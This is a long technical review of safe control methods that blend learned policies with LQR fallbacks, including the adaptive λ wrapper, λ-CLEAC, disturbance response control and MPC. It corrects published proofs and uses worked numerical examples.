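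The published proof solves the recursion incorrectly and gets growth of order μᵗ, or γᵗ if that is larger. Li's thesis repeats the mistake. This result would imply that a policy with μ below 1 keeps the loop exponentially stable even before λ reaches zero. But in the running example, the policy u = 0 has μ = 0.79, and the state grows by 20% per step while λ is 1. The blended phase shrinks the state only if γ + μ is below 1.

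The theorem survives the correction. Call t₀ the first time at which λ is zero. By then the state has grown by at most C_F(γ + μ)^t₀, and Lemma 4 takes over:

‖x(t)‖ ≤ C_F²(γ + μ)^t₀·γ^(t−t₀)·‖x(0)‖ for every t after t₀.

Since t₀ is finite, the factor in front of the decaying term is a constant, and exponential stability allows any constant. The proof does not depend on whether a particular blend is stable, so it holds even though fixed averaging can fail.

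### A finite period of use

t₀ is finite because λ must decrease by α at each step. It reaches zero after about 1/α steps, however well the black-box policy has performed. For a cart-pole controller that acts every 0.02 seconds, α = 0.01 means the learned policy is used for about two seconds, and only the fallback runs after that.

Li and colleagues describe one exception, in which the state reaches exactly zero first and λ can converge to a positive limit. But in a typical stable loop the state approaches zero without reaching it, as in the running example, where LQR leaves 41% of the deviation at each step. The exception also has little practical value, since a system at rest at its target needs no corrections from either controller.

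This makes the method better suited to short tasks than to continuous operation. Over a long run, the learned policy contributes only briefly at the start, and the LQR controller runs the rest of the time. A user could periodically restart the algorithm at λ = 1, but each restart allows another period of growth. The theorem covers this only if the fallback runs long enough between restarts to undo that growth, and the required time depends on μ, which the user does not know.

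One could also drop the forced decrease, as Li and colleagues did in their experiments. They replaced the fixed α with an upper limit of 0.2 on the learned step so that the wrapper would not move to LQR too quickly. Limiting how fast λ falls does not make it reach zero, so the argument for a finite t₀ no longer applies.

### How far the state can travel first

The constant in front of the decaying term can be enormous. Take the running example with an exact linear model and the black-box policy u = 0.5x, and let λ fall by exactly α per step. At each step the loop multiplies the state by 0.41 + 1.29λ. With α = 0.1 and a start at 1, the state goes to 1.70, 2.67, 3.85, 5.05, 5.97 and 6.29. At that point λ has dropped below the stability threshold of 0.46, and the state comes back through 5.81, 4.62, 3.07 and 1.65 to 0.67. Smaller step sizes give the black-box policy longer to do damage:

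| α | Steps with λ above 0 | Peak, as a multiple of the start | Steps to the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 3,200 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7.9 million | 55 |

The peak grows exponentially in 1/α, because λ stays above the threshold for about 0.54/α steps and each of those steps multiplies the state by more than 1. With α = 0.01, the state is above its starting value for 98 steps. By step 100 it has fallen to 0.28, and from there LQR shrinks it as usual. Every row of the table is exponentially stable, but the peak in the last row is too large for any operator to accept.

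The theorem's bound is even looser because it treats λ as 1 throughout the blended phase. It allows a peak of 1.7¹⁰, or 202, for α = 0.1, and of about 10²³ for α = 0.01. If λ is kept in the bound, the factor γ + μ becomes γ + λμ, and the bound matches this run exactly.

A large α does not guarantee a small peak, because the peak also depends on the policy. With α = 0.1 and the more aggressive policy u = 5x, the state reaches 92,000 times its starting value. To guarantee a maximum excursion in advance, a user needs a bound on D, which a policy that only returns actions does not provide.

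These figures describe what the theorem permits. The learned λ′ would do much better here, because with an exact model it is zero at time 1 and the state never exceeds 1.7. The theorem holds for any rule for choosing λ′, so the user can also add a safeguard. For example, setting λ′ to 0 as soon as the state has doubled keeps the peak for u = 0.5x below 2.9 at any α up to 0.1. The learned formula comes with no proof that it will lower λ′ in time when the model is wrong.

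### When the actuator has a limit

On a linear system, a large transient is undesirable but does no lasting harm, because LQR works equally well from any distance. Real actuators have limits, so a large transient can push the state too far to recover. Suppose the running example can apply only actions between −1 and 1, ten times the limit considered earlier, and the wrapper clips anything larger. The recoverable range is then also ten times wider. LQR with clipping recovers from any starting state between −5 and 5, and no controller can recover from a state beyond that range.

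With α = 0.1 and a starting state of x = 1, the first four actions are 0.50, 0.63, 0.64 and 0.43, all within the limit, and they take the state to 1.70, 2.67, 3.85 and 5.05. The fallback can no longer bring the state back, even though λ has only fallen to 0.6 and no action has been clipped. The state is near 7.7 after ten steps, when λ reaches 0 and LQR takes full control, and near 21 after twenty. Clipping both controllers' actions before blending them does not change the outcome, because the fourth state is then 5.02, which is still too large for the fallback to correct.

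The clipped system violates the theorem's bound on the residual's Lipschitz constant. In the theorem's form, the system is x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + f, where the residual f is the clipped action minus the requested one. This residual vanishes at the target, as required. But once the request exceeds the clipping limit, each extra unit of requested action changes f by a full unit, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, three times the bound. The paper's vehicle-charging model also puts constraint violations into f. When a charging session ends, the residual is −x − u, which changes by one unit per unit of state. This also exceeds the theorem's bound, which is always below 1.

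The theorem's conclusion, convergence from every starting state, cannot hold for a linear system that diverges on its own and has limited actuators. A local version is possible, because the premises hold as long as no requested action exceeds the actuator limit. But the trajectory has to stay in the region where the fallback works, so the range of safe starting states is the size of that region divided by the height of the transient. For the policy u = 0.5x and α = 0.1, the wrapper recovers only from starts within about 0.8 of the target, compared with 5 for LQR alone. For α = 0.01, the range shrinks to about 0.0000006.

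## What the method guarantees about cost, and how it performed on cart-pole and vehicle charging

Li and colleagues also prove a cost guarantee, which bounds the adaptive wrapper's competitive ratio when the black-box policy is close to optimal. They tested the wrapper in two simulations.

### The consistency error

A policy π is ε-consistent if, for every state x and every time t,

‖π(x) − π*ₜ(x)‖ ≤ ε‖x‖,

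where π*ₜ is the best policy at time t for a controller that knows all the residual functions in hindsight.

At the target the right-hand side is zero, so π must choose the same action as π*ₜ. That action is zero, because the residual vanishes there and any push would only add cost. The definition therefore excludes u = 0.5x + 0.01. It also excludes any policy whose error grows faster than the state. In the running example with an exact model, u = −0.79x + x³ is nearly optimal close to the target, but far from it the error exceeds the bound for any finite ε.

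The definition also compares one fixed policy with a best policy that may change over time. Suppose the residual in the running example is 0.3x for a long period and −0.3x afterwards. The best feedback is about −1.09x in the first period and −0.54x in the second, so every policy that sees only the state has an ε of at least 0.27.

A user cannot measure ε because π*ₜ depends on the unknown residual. One query can be enough to show that ε is large, as with the example's black-box policy, whose ε is 1.29 when the model is exact. Further queries cannot establish that ε is small, however many the user makes, because the definition also covers untested states.

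### The competitive-ratio theorem

Theorem 3 of Li and colleagues bounds the competitive ratio, for small enough C and ε, by

(1 − λ)·M + O(1/(1 − 2‖H‖ε/σ)) + O(C‖x(0)‖), with M = (2κ/σ)·(C_F‖P‖/(1 − ρ))².

Here λ is the limit of the confidence coefficient as the run goes on, and the other symbols mean the same as in the stability proof. Each O(·) omits a constant factor.

M reflects the performance lost by relying on LQR, which ignores the residual. The expression with ε reflects the performance lost to the black-box policy's errors, and it grows without limit as ε approaches σ/(2‖H‖). The last expression arises because the wrapper and the best controller follow different paths, along which the residuals differ.

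In the running example, P = 1.95 and 1 − ρ = 0.59, which makes M about 43. The theorem requires the consistency error ε to be below 1/5.9, or about 0.17. Without its hidden constant, the policy-error expression is 2.4 at ε = 0.1 and 18 at ε = 0.16. The example's black-box policy has ε = 1.29, far above the theorem's limit.

The limit on C is even stricter. Both the paper and Li's thesis use the same symbol for a system constant and its reciprocal, so the printed condition is ambiguous. Under the reading the proof requires, C must be below about 0.06 in the running example, compared with 0.33 for stability. With a residual of 0.06x, the cost of LQR alone is only 0.6% above that of the best controller, so in this example the theorem applies only where a learned policy could barely reduce the cost. With a residual of 0.3x, LQR's cost is 24% above the best controller's and a good policy would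 be useful, but the theorem no longer applies.

### The proof: freezing the residuals

For a linear system with given disturbances, there is an exact formula for how much a controller loses by departing from the best action. The formula does not carry over directly, because the residual depends on the path the system takes. Li and colleagues get around this with an auxiliary linear system. They take the best path in hindsight, record the residual w(t) at each step of it, and define

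x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t),

where w(t) is now a fixed list of numbers that no action can change. The best action u′ in this system is the one for correctly forecast disturbances, which is the LQR action plus a correction for the disturbances still to come.

The best actions for the true system produce the same path in the auxiliary system, at the same cost, OPT. The auxiliary system's optimal cost is therefore at most OPT, so a bound on the wrapper's loss relative to that optimal cost also holds relative to OPT.

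In the running example with f = 0.3x and a starting state of 1, the best path is 1, 0.41, 0.17, ..., so the frozen disturbances are 0.3, 0.12, 0.05, .... The best first action is −1.03 in the auxiliary problem and −1.09 in the true system. They differ because the auxiliary problem fixes the later disturbances, so a stronger action can't make them smaller.

The proof then compares the wrapper with u′:

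1. Write the wrapper's action as u′ + η. If the wrapper met exactly the disturbances w(t), its extra cost would be Σ ηᵀHη.
2. The wrapper in fact meets the residuals on its own path. Correcting for this adds several products, each containing the difference between the two sets of residuals. Those differences are proportional to C, and they give the expression O(C‖x(0)‖).
3. Split η into λ(t) times the gap between the black-box action and u′, plus 1 − λ(t) times the gap between the LQR action and u′.
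4. The LQR gap is the correction for future disturbances that u′ contains. Large disturbances are costly even for the best controller, so a constant times OPT bounds this part. The constant leads to M.
5. The black-box gap consists of the distance from û to π*ₜ, which is at most ε‖x‖, and the distance from π*ₜ to u′. Over the whole run, the ε part adds up to at most a multiple of ε times the wrapper's own cost, ALG.
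6. ALG now appears on both sides of the inequality. Collecting it on the left leaves ALG·(1 − 2‖H‖ε/σ), which is useful only if the bracket is positive.

The limit of 0.17 therefore comes from the algebra, not from any change in the control loop's behaviour at that distance. With an exact model, any linear policy within 0.59 of LQR is stable by itself, and the cost of one at a distance of 0.17 is at most about 7% higher than that of LQR.

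Step 5 has a gap. The proof tries to bound the distance from π*ₜ to u′ by summing it over the states the wrapper visits and comparing the sum with OPT, but OPT limits only the actions along the optimal path. One can repair the argument by using the LQR action as an intermediate point, since it is within a multiple of C‖x‖ of π*ₜ. This adds another multiple of ALG to the right-hand side, so C must be even smaller.

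The factor ‖x(0)‖ at the end of the bound looks like an artefact. Each product in step 2 has two factors proportional to the starting distance, so the product is of order C‖x(0)‖². OPT is at least σ‖x(0)‖², so dividing by it leaves a contribution of order C wherever the system starts.

In the last line of the proof, M includes a factor of ‖H‖ that the theorem's statement omits. For the running example with an exact model, a perfect black-box policy and λ = 0, that line gives a ratio of about 141. The true ratio is 1, because the black-box policy, LQR and the best controller are all the same.

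### When the confidence coefficient tends to zero

The factor 1 − λ is meant to shrink the contribution of M to the bound when the learned policy is good. It comes from replacing the weight on LQR at each step with the largest weight LQR gets at any step. The algorithm normally drives λ to 0, so this largest weight is 1, and the bound includes M in full even when the learned policy is perfect.

Li and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a larger limiting λ gives a better cost bound but slower convergence. In almost every run, the forced decrease in λ prevents users from making this choice. They can still prolong the learned policy's influence with a smaller α, but α does not appear in the bound.

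Actual costs can be much better than this suggests, because a deviation that dies out incurs most of its cost in the first few steps, while λ is still high. The following costs are for the running example with a start at 1, α = 0.1 and the learned λ′:

| True residual | Black-box policy | Best cost in hindsight | LQR alone | Adaptive wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3x | −1.09x | 2.63 | 3.25 | 2.64 |
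| 0.3x | 0.5x | 2.63 | 3.25 | 14.3 |
| 0 | 0.5x | 1.95 | 1.95 | 6.89 |

In the top row, the black-box policy is the best one for the true system, and the wrapper achieves nearly all of the possible cost reduction. This would not carry over to a system with continual disturbances, because late steps would add as much to the cost as early ones, and LQR alone would control the late steps.

The bad policy raises the cost only through its first action, which the wrapper applies unchanged. When the model is exact, that action adds 2.95ε² to the cost, so the ratio is 1 + 1.51ε². The ratio has no upper limit over all possible policies, so the wrapper lacks what the online-algorithms literature calls a robustness guarantee.

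Li and colleagues contrast this with linear systems with predicted disturbances, where a bound holds however bad the predictions are. They attribute the difference to nonlinearity. But the system in the table's bottom row is exactly linear, which suggests a simpler cause. Starting at λ = 1 with an arbitrary policy is enough to rule out such a bound.

The stability theorem implies a finite ratio for any given ε and α, but the ratio can be large. If λ falls by only 0.1 per step in the bottom-row case, the total cost is 217, or 111 times that of LQR.

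### Cart-pole

For the cart-pole test, Li and colleagues took four ready-made agents from the Stable-Baselines3 library, each trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm: A2C, ARS, PPO and TRPO. They replaced the environment's reward with a quadratic cost, using Q = I and R = 0.0001. For each starting angle θ, they ran ten tests with the actual angle within 0.05 radians of θ. They designed the LQR controller for a cart of 2 kg and a pole of 0.2 kg, twice the true masses.

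When the pole angle θ was large, the A2C and PPO agents became unstable, but the adaptive policy still stabilised the system. The stability comparison starts at 0.4 radians, about 23 degrees. The standard cart-pole environment ends an episode once the pole leans more than 12 degrees, so an agent trained there would not have encountered such angles. Li and colleagues describe the adaptive policy's cost as a trade-off between the agents and LQR.

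The implementation differs from the algorithm in the theorems. Each agent can only push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, and the researchers reduced LQR to the same two choices. If the controllers agree, the blended force is the full 10 newtons. If they disagree, it is 10·(2λ − 1) newtons in the agent's direction, so the force reverses when λ is below 0.5.

This makes the comparison with a fixed λ of 0.8 a weak test of averaging. At that setting, LQR can reduce the force from 10 to 6 newtons but can't reverse it, so the agent's action always determines which way the cart is pushed. The comparison also doesn't test the negative result about averaging, because that result concerns two stabilising controllers and the agent is already unstable at that angle.

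The adaptive version replaces the fixed α with a learned step capped at 0.2, so LQR needs at least three steps, or 0.06 seconds, to gain control of the direction.

The error in the masses also has less effect than it might seem. Li and colleagues describe about 50% error in the masses and lengths, but their parameter list gives only one pole length. If that length is correct, doubling both masses leaves A unchanged and halves B. An LQR designed with the halved B produces twice the output of one designed with the correct B and four times the penalty on control effort. This factor of two makes no difference once the output is reduced to a direction.

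A deliberate offset is a more serious handicap. The researchers add 15 to the LQR output before taking its sign, to represent a poor linear model and noise, so the fallback applies full force to one side even when the pole is upright and the cart is at rest at its target.

The paper reports no check of the theorem's bound on the residual's Lipschitz constant, but its parameters are enough for one. Because the true B is twice the assumed one, the residual changes by at least 0.0104 per unit of force, so C is at least 0.0104. The stability theorem requires C to be below (1 − ρ)/(C_F(1 + ‖K‖)), and two facts limit the size of that fraction:

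- Any linear feedback that stabilises the assumed model must respond to a leaning pole with more than 21.6 newtons per radian, so ‖K‖ is above 21.6.
- A displacement of the cart does not shrink in the first two steps, because the cart must initially move the wrong way to tilt the pole. Hence ‖F²‖ is above 1, C_F is above 1/ρ², and (1 − ρ)/C_F is below ρ²(1 − ρ), which never exceeds 0.15.

The limit on C is therefore below 0.007, and the mass error alone violates it. The adaptive policy stabilised the system even though the theorem does not cover it. This is evidence that the method works as a heuristic, and suggests that the theorem's condition is much stricter than necessary.

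### Vehicle charging

In the second test, Li and colleagues simulate a site with five chargers, using records from a public garage with 54. The state lists how much energy each vehicle still needs, the action u allocates energy every five minutes, and a shared line limits the total to 6.6 kW. The linear model has A = B = I. As printed, it adds the delivered energy to the remaining demand, so u needs a minus sign to make physical sense. The residual includes arrivals, departures and constraint violations.

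The black-box policy is a neural network trained with SAC, or soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm, on data from May to August 2019. Work-from-home policies later changed the charging pattern. Before COVID-19, arrivals clustered around a peak, and afterwards they were more evenly spread through the day. The average total rewards in three test periods were:

| Test period | SAC | Adaptive policy | Difference |
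|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2019 | 1601.9 | 1489.3 | −7.0% |
| February–May 2020 | 765.7 | 839.7 | +9.7% |
| May–August 2021 | 1540.3 | 1951.2 | +26.7% |

Li and colleagues describe the first pair of results as "matching", although the adaptive policy earned 7% less, a plausible trade-off for protection against a changed environment. They attribute the 2021 gap to the SAC agent's bias towards the old charging pattern. Yet the agent's reward was only 4% lower in 2021 than in late 2019, while the adaptive policy's was 31% higher. The 2021 period may have offered more reward that the agent failed to collect, or that year's charging pattern may have suited LQR.

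The theorems do not apply to vehicle charging, because arriving vehicles make the residual nonzero at the target. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and take the results as evidence that the method works even when some assumptions fail. The reward also differs from the quadratic cost in the theorems. It adds a term for delivered energy and subtracts terms for electricity costs, unfinished charging and vehicles that leave before they are full.

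The charging test measures how well the wrapper performs when the data change, but it provides little evidence about stability. A vehicle never needs more energy than its battery can hold, and it eventually leaves, so even a very bad charging policy cannot make the remaining demand grow without limit.

The comparison also lacks a row for LQR alone. A day has 288 five-minute steps, and λ can only fall during a run, so LQR may have controlled most of the charging. The paper gives no step size for this test, but with α = 0.05 the SAC agent would lose all influence after 100 minutes. The 26.7% gain could then come almost entirely from LQR, in which case LQR alone would have performed as well in 2021.

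## Mixing responses to disturbances instead of actions

Shen and colleagues object that the decreasing λ permanently discards the learned policy, even if that policy would do well later, and that it can't match the best possible cost even when the learned policy is optimal. These drawbacks matter little for a single deviation but a lot when disturbances keep arriving.

λ has to decrease because averaging two controllers' actions can destabilise the system. Shen and colleagues therefore average the controllers' responses to disturbances instead.

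### The path without control

Suppose that the linear model is exact apart from outside disturbances w, so the system is x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t). The natural state is the path this system would take with no control at all. It starts at x(0) and follows

x_nat(t+1) = A x_nat(t) + w(t).

A user who knows A and B can compute the natural state during operation, because each disturbance is the difference between the new state and the model's prediction: w(t) = x(t+1) − Ax(t) − Bu(t). The controller's actions do not affect the natural state.

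*Improper Learning for Non-Stochastic Control* (Simchowitz, Singh and Hazan, 2020) introduced disturbance response control, the version that Shen and colleagues use. Its aim was to learn a controller while the system runs. Each action is a weighted sum of recent "Nature's y's", the outputs the system would have produced without control. Gradient descent can find good weights because the loss is convex in them, though it is not convex in a feedback gain.

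Ordinary linear feedback u = −Kx also has this form. With F = A − BK, it equals

u(t) = −K x_nat(t) + Σ K Fⁱ⁻¹ B K x_nat(t−i), summed over i from 1 to t.

Shen and colleagues print the factors in an order that is generally correct only for a single state variable. For the system x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) and the feedback u = −0.3x, the weights on the current and earlier natural states are −0.3, 0.09, 0.018, 0.0036 and so on. They shrink quickly, so a short window of recent natural states is enough. Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear policies, showing that the error from using only the last h + 1 natural states shrinks exponentially in h. The result requires that the policy's actions change at a bounded rate with the state and that the effect of the starting point on the trajectory decays exponentially over time.

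Averaging is safe in this form because the system is linear. If the action sequence u₁ produces the path x₁ and u₂ produces x₂ under the same disturbances, then λu₁ + (1 − λ)u₂ produces exactly λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂. In an ordinary blend, each controller computes its action from a state that the other helped to produce, which is how the loops F₁ and F₂ destabilised each other. Averaging their actions took the state from (1, 1) to about (58, 58) in ten steps, whereas averaging their responses takes it to about (0.02, 0.02).

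The underlying idea dates from the 1970s and is named after the control theorist Dante Youla. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for a linear system, every stabilising controller can be built from a single known one by adding a stable system that responds only to "surprises", meaning differences between predicted and actual measurements. The space of such stable systems is convex, unlike the space of stabilising gains.

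### The λ-CLEAC algorithm

Shen and colleagues call their wrapper λ-CLEAC, for "convex learning assisted control". The user supplies A and B, both controllers as functions of the natural state, a bound R_mb on how far the state strays under the fallback alone, and a threshold L above zero. At every step the wrapper does the following:

1. Observe the state, compute the latest disturbance and update the natural state.
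2. Compute the learned action u_ml and the fallback action u_mb from recent natural states.
3. Update the simulated state x_ml, which is where the system would be if the learned policy had run alone from the start under the same disturbances.
4. If the size of x_ml is at most R_mb + L, set λ to 1. Otherwise set λ = L/(‖x_ml‖ − R_mb).
5. Apply λu_ml + (1 − λ)u_mb.

The formula in step 4 sets λ so that λ‖x_ml‖ + (1 − λ)R_mb equals R_mb + L. So if the real state were the weighted average of the two simulated ones, its size could never exceed R_mb + L. With R_mb = 1 and L = 1, ‖x_ml‖ = 5 gives λ = 0.25. If ‖x_ml‖ later falls below 2, λ returns to 1, so the wrapper can use the learned policy again after a bad period.

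But the real state equals that average only while λ stays constant. When λ changes, the past actions still reflect the old weights. Each change therefore leaves a gap between the real state and the new average, equal to the change in λ times the distance between the two simulated states. Neither controller corrects this gap, because neither responds to the real state directly. The gap evolves as the uncontrolled system does, so it fades if A is stable and grows if unstable.

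### The guarantees and the threshold

The theorems assume that ‖Aᵗ‖ ≤ C_A·ρᵗ for some ρ below 1, so any deviation dies out without control. They also assume that neither controller's action exceeds a size U. The state then satisfies

‖x(t)‖ ≤ R_mb + L + 2C_A U‖B‖/(1 − ρ²).

Shen and colleagues call this input-to-state stability, but the bound is weaker. It allows a system that starts at the target to leave even when there are no disturbances, which input-to-state stability rules out.

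The second theorem concerns regret:

Regret(λ-CLEAC) ≤ Regret(learned policy) + (4C_L C_A U‖B‖/(1 − ρ))·Σ(1 − λ(t)),

where C_L bounds the slope of the cost. The sum counts how often, and how strongly, the wrapper overrode the learned policy. If the simulated state never crosses the threshold, λ is always 1 and the wrapper costs exactly as much as the learned policy. This answers the second objection to the decreasing λ. There is no corresponding bound relative to the fallback's cost, so the regret theorem offers little protection when the learned policy is bad.

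A larger L raises the bound on the state but makes overrides rarer, which lowers the bound on regret. The user chooses L in advance, without knowing how good the policy is.

Shen and colleagues extend both results to systems where A and B change over time and the user needs to know only their values so far. They also extend them to dynamics with an unknown residual r(x) that has Lipschitz constant ε. This residual adds a term proportional to εT to the regret bound, where T is the length of the run, so the average loss per step may not approach zero even when the learned policy is excellent. Their informal statement gives no upper limit on ε, but one is necessary. With A = 0.5 and r(x) = 0.6x, the state grows by 10% per step without control, and limited actions cannot stabilise the system from every starting state.

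In the paper's simulation of a linear system, the learned controller is periodically unstable, the fallback is always stable, and L is 10. The coefficient λ repeatedly falls and recovers, while the state stays below the theoretical bound. As L increases, the state gets larger and the cost falls towards that of the learned controller, which evidently had the lower cost of the two in this test despite its unstable periods. Staying below the bound is weak evidence for the λ rule, because the premises alone limit how large the state can get.

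### What the premises already guarantee

The applied action differs from the fallback's by at most 2U at each step. Every such difference enters through B and then decays as the uncontrolled system does. Adding them up gives

‖x(t)‖ ≤ R_mb + 2C_A U‖B‖/(1 − ρ)

for any rule that sets λ between 0 and 1, including λ = 1 forever. The theorem divides the last part by 1 + ρ, which at best halves it, and then adds L. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on an elementary bound of this kind. It adds a learned action to a stabilising model-based controller and proves that the state remains bounded because the learned action, the disturbance and the model error are all bounded.

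The running example violates the first premise, since A = 1.2. Suppose the user runs λ-CLEAC on it anyway with the black-box policy u = 0.5x, the LQR fallback, R_mb = 1 and L = 1. From a start at 1 without disturbances, the fourth column of the table shows the result:

| Step | Simulated learned state | λ | Real state, original system | Real state, LQR inside the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
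| 2 | 2.89 | 0.53 | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| 3 | 4.91 | 0.26 | 4.17 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 8.35 | 0.14 | 5.59 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 14.2 | 0.08 | 7.26 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 202 | 0.005 | 21.9 | 2.21 |

The system diverges even though λ tends to zero, because the fallback's actions also tend to zero. Those actions suit the simulated path on which LQR ran from the start, and that path has already reached the target.

The remedy is to put a stabilising controller inside the system first, as Simchowitz and colleagues also do for unstable systems. Setting u = −0.79x + v, where v is a correction to LQR, turns the running example into x(t+1) = 0.41x(t) + v(t). The fallback's correction is zero, and the learned policy's is 1.29 times its simulated state. The state now stays bounded, as the last column of the table shows.

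The state still does not converge to the target. λ falls in inverse proportion to the simulated state while the learned correction grows in direct proportion to it, so their product approaches a constant push of 1.29L. This push holds the state near 2.2L indefinitely. With L = 1, each step then adds 4.9 to the cost, whereas LQR alone would have had a total cost of 1.95 over the run. The decreasing λ does bring this system to its target, though with large transients.

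The learned correction in this example grows without limit, which violates the second premise. Clipping it at 10 satisfies the premise, and the state then peaks at 3.2 and settles near 1.1. Since the fallback's correction is zero, the two corrections differ by at most U, so the elementary bound falls to 17.8, below the theorem's bound of 26. The elementary bound is lower whenever the fallback serves as the inner controller, because U/(1 − ρ) is always less than 2U/(1 − ρ²). The λ rule is useful here, since the learned policy alone would take the clipped system to 16.8, but the theorem does not capture this benefit.

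The rule can also drive the state further from the target than either controller would alone. Suppose the system starts at the target, L is 0.1, and the learned policy repeatedly sends the simulated state from 0 to 10 and straight back. λ is 1 on each outward step and 0.01 on each return step, so the wrapper applies the full outward push but almost none of the correction, and the real state climbs to about 12.

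Shen and colleagues justify the limit on actions by noting that real actuators saturate. But in an unstable system, the inner controller also needs part of the actuator's range, so the correction cannot use all of it. If the running example can apply only actions between −1 and 1, the user can reserve 0.42 for the correction and leave the rest for LQR. The actuator then never saturates, provided the system starts within about 0.7 of the target and meets no disturbances. LQR alone, with its actions clipped to the same range, recovers from starts up to 5 from the target.

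### More than one query per step

The algorithm needs the learned policy's actions along a simulated path. Once λ drops below 1, this path separates from the real one, so the algorithm can't simply use the policy's action in the current real state. The user therefore needs a copy of the policy that accepts simulated states. This is easy if the policy takes a short list of positions and speeds, but a policy that takes camera images would need rendered images of the simulated states.

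The user cannot avoid the simulation by converting the policy to a function of recent natural states, because the conversion theorem covers only policies that already stabilise the system. For the running example's black-box policy, with LQR inside the system, the weights on past natural states are 1.67, 2.84, 4.84 and so on, growing by 70% for each step back in time, so no finite window is long enough. If the system is stable and the disturbances are bounded, a continuous function of a fixed number of natural states always gives bounded actions, so a policy that diverges cannot be written in this form.

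The policy's past actions also affect the simulation for a long time. If the policy in the table became as good as LQR after step 10, the simulated state would need six more steps to fall back below 2 and restore λ to 1.

### Training inside a stable class

A designer who can still train the policy has a simpler option, which is to choose a network architecture that is stable for every setting of its weights. Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Neural System Level Synthesis*, write the controller as

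u = K′(x) + M(w),

where K′ is a stabilising base controller and M is a trainable map from past disturbances to corrections. M must be stable, meaning that disturbances of finite total size produce corrections of finite total size. They build M from recurrent equilibrium networks, a type of neural network that can satisfy this condition automatically. Gradient descent can then change the weights freely without ever leaving the set of stabilising controllers. In simulations, they trained vehicles to pass through a narrow valley without colliding, using runs of 100 steps. Over 500 steps, the accumulated cost levelled off both before and after training, as it should if stability does not depend on the weights. *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps* (2026) extends this approach to controllers that change during operation. It too requires a stable system or a stabilising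 inner controller.

For many nonlinear systems, the designer has only an LQR gain that works near the target. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (Furieri, 2026) proves that such a gain is enough for a local version of the result. Adding the output of any suitable stable internal dynamics to the linear feedback keeps the loop exponentially stable near the target, and every smooth controller with that property has this form. The theorem does not give the size of the region of stability.

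Controllers that respond only to disturbances can be hard to train, because even the simple rule u = −Kx requires the network to reconstruct the state from the disturbance history. Furieri, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *MAD*, split the action into a magnitude and a direction:

u(t) = |M(w) + a(t)|·D(x).

M is again a stable map, a(t) is a signal that depends on the starting state and has finite total size, and D is any function of past and present states whose output has size at most 1. D can be an ordinary neural network because it cannot enlarge the action. In a test with two simulated robots crossing a corridor, the researchers swapped the robots' starting areas after training. The MAD policies performed about as well as a standard network and much better than policies that responded only to disturbances.

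Model error limits how strongly the magnitude may respond to estimated disturbances. If the model of the running example with LQR inside is off by 0.1x, the condition in *MAD* allows a magnitude of up to 3.3 times the estimated disturbances, compared with about 0.76 times if the model is off by 0.3x. With no model, only a(t) remains, and the learned part has to fade out over time, much as it does under a decreasing λ.

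Stability does not ensure a low cost under disturbances that the training data lacked. Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025) address this in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*. They start with a probability distribution over controllers that are all stabilising by construction, then shift it towards those with low cost on S recorded disturbance sequences. A controller drawn at random from the result has, with probability at least 1 − δ, a true cost no higher than

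average cost on the data + (1/η)·ln(q/p) + (1/η)·ln(1/δ) + ηC²/(8S).

Here p and q are the controller's probability densities before and after the shift, C is the largest possible cost, and η sets how much weight the data get. For C = 1, δ = 0.2 and the recommended η, the last two terms add 0.32 to the bound with 8 sequences and 0.04 with 512.

These methods guarantee stability through the policy's architecture, and a frozen policy usually has a different architecture. Rewriting the frozen policy as a base controller plus a stable map would require its equations, and is impossible if the policy destabilises the system. Training a new network to imitate it would produce a different policy, which might need new approval.

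The direction D in a MAD policy is a partial exception, because the proof allows D to be any function. A user could clip a frozen policy's correction to a limit that shrinks over time, and the result would formally be a MAD policy. In the running example with LQR inside, a limit of 0.9ᵗ keeps a state that starts at 1 below 1.5, and the state then shrinks by about 10% per step. Including M(w) would raise the limit again after each disturbance, so the policy could keep contributing. Furieri and colleagues train both parts together and do not test the method on a frozen policy. A policy trained without the limit may perform poorly under it.

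## Mixing predictions inside a model predictive controller

If the learned component supplies forecasts rather than actions, λ can weight the forecasts, and a planner then turns them into an action. The planner is usually model predictive control (MPC), which repeats three operations at every step:

1. Measure the state and collect predictions for the next k steps.
2. Find the k actions with the lowest predicted cost that keep the predicted states and actions within their limits.
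3. Apply the first action and discard the rest.

MPC can respect constraints that LQR ignores, but a short plan does not ensure stability. In the running example, MPC with k = 1 and a cost of x² + u² for the current step only chooses u = 0, because the action affects only later states, whose cost is not counted. The state then diverges. Adding a terminal cost of 1.95x² for the last predicted state makes the action identical to LQR's.

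MPC also needs recursive feasibility, which means that if the optimisation has a solution now, it will have one at the next step. *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) ensures this by forcing the last predicted state into a control-invariant set, where every state has an allowed action that keeps the system in the set. Perez, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints*, review a way to do without this constraint on the last state. If the optimal planned cost falls at every step by at least a fixed fraction of the current step's cost, it serves as a Lyapunov function. Feasibility then requires the whole set of allowed states to be control invariant, which they call "very hard to ensure".

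### Scaling a forecast in a linear system

The 2021 method of Li and colleagues, which adds λ times a forecast-based correction to the LQR action, is MPC for a linear system with no constraints and the LQR matrix P as the terminal cost. With F = A − BK and H = R + BᵀPB as before, its closed loop is

x(t+1) = (A − BK)x(t) + w(t) − λBH⁻¹Bᵀ Σ (Fᵀ)^(τ−t) P ŵ(τ).

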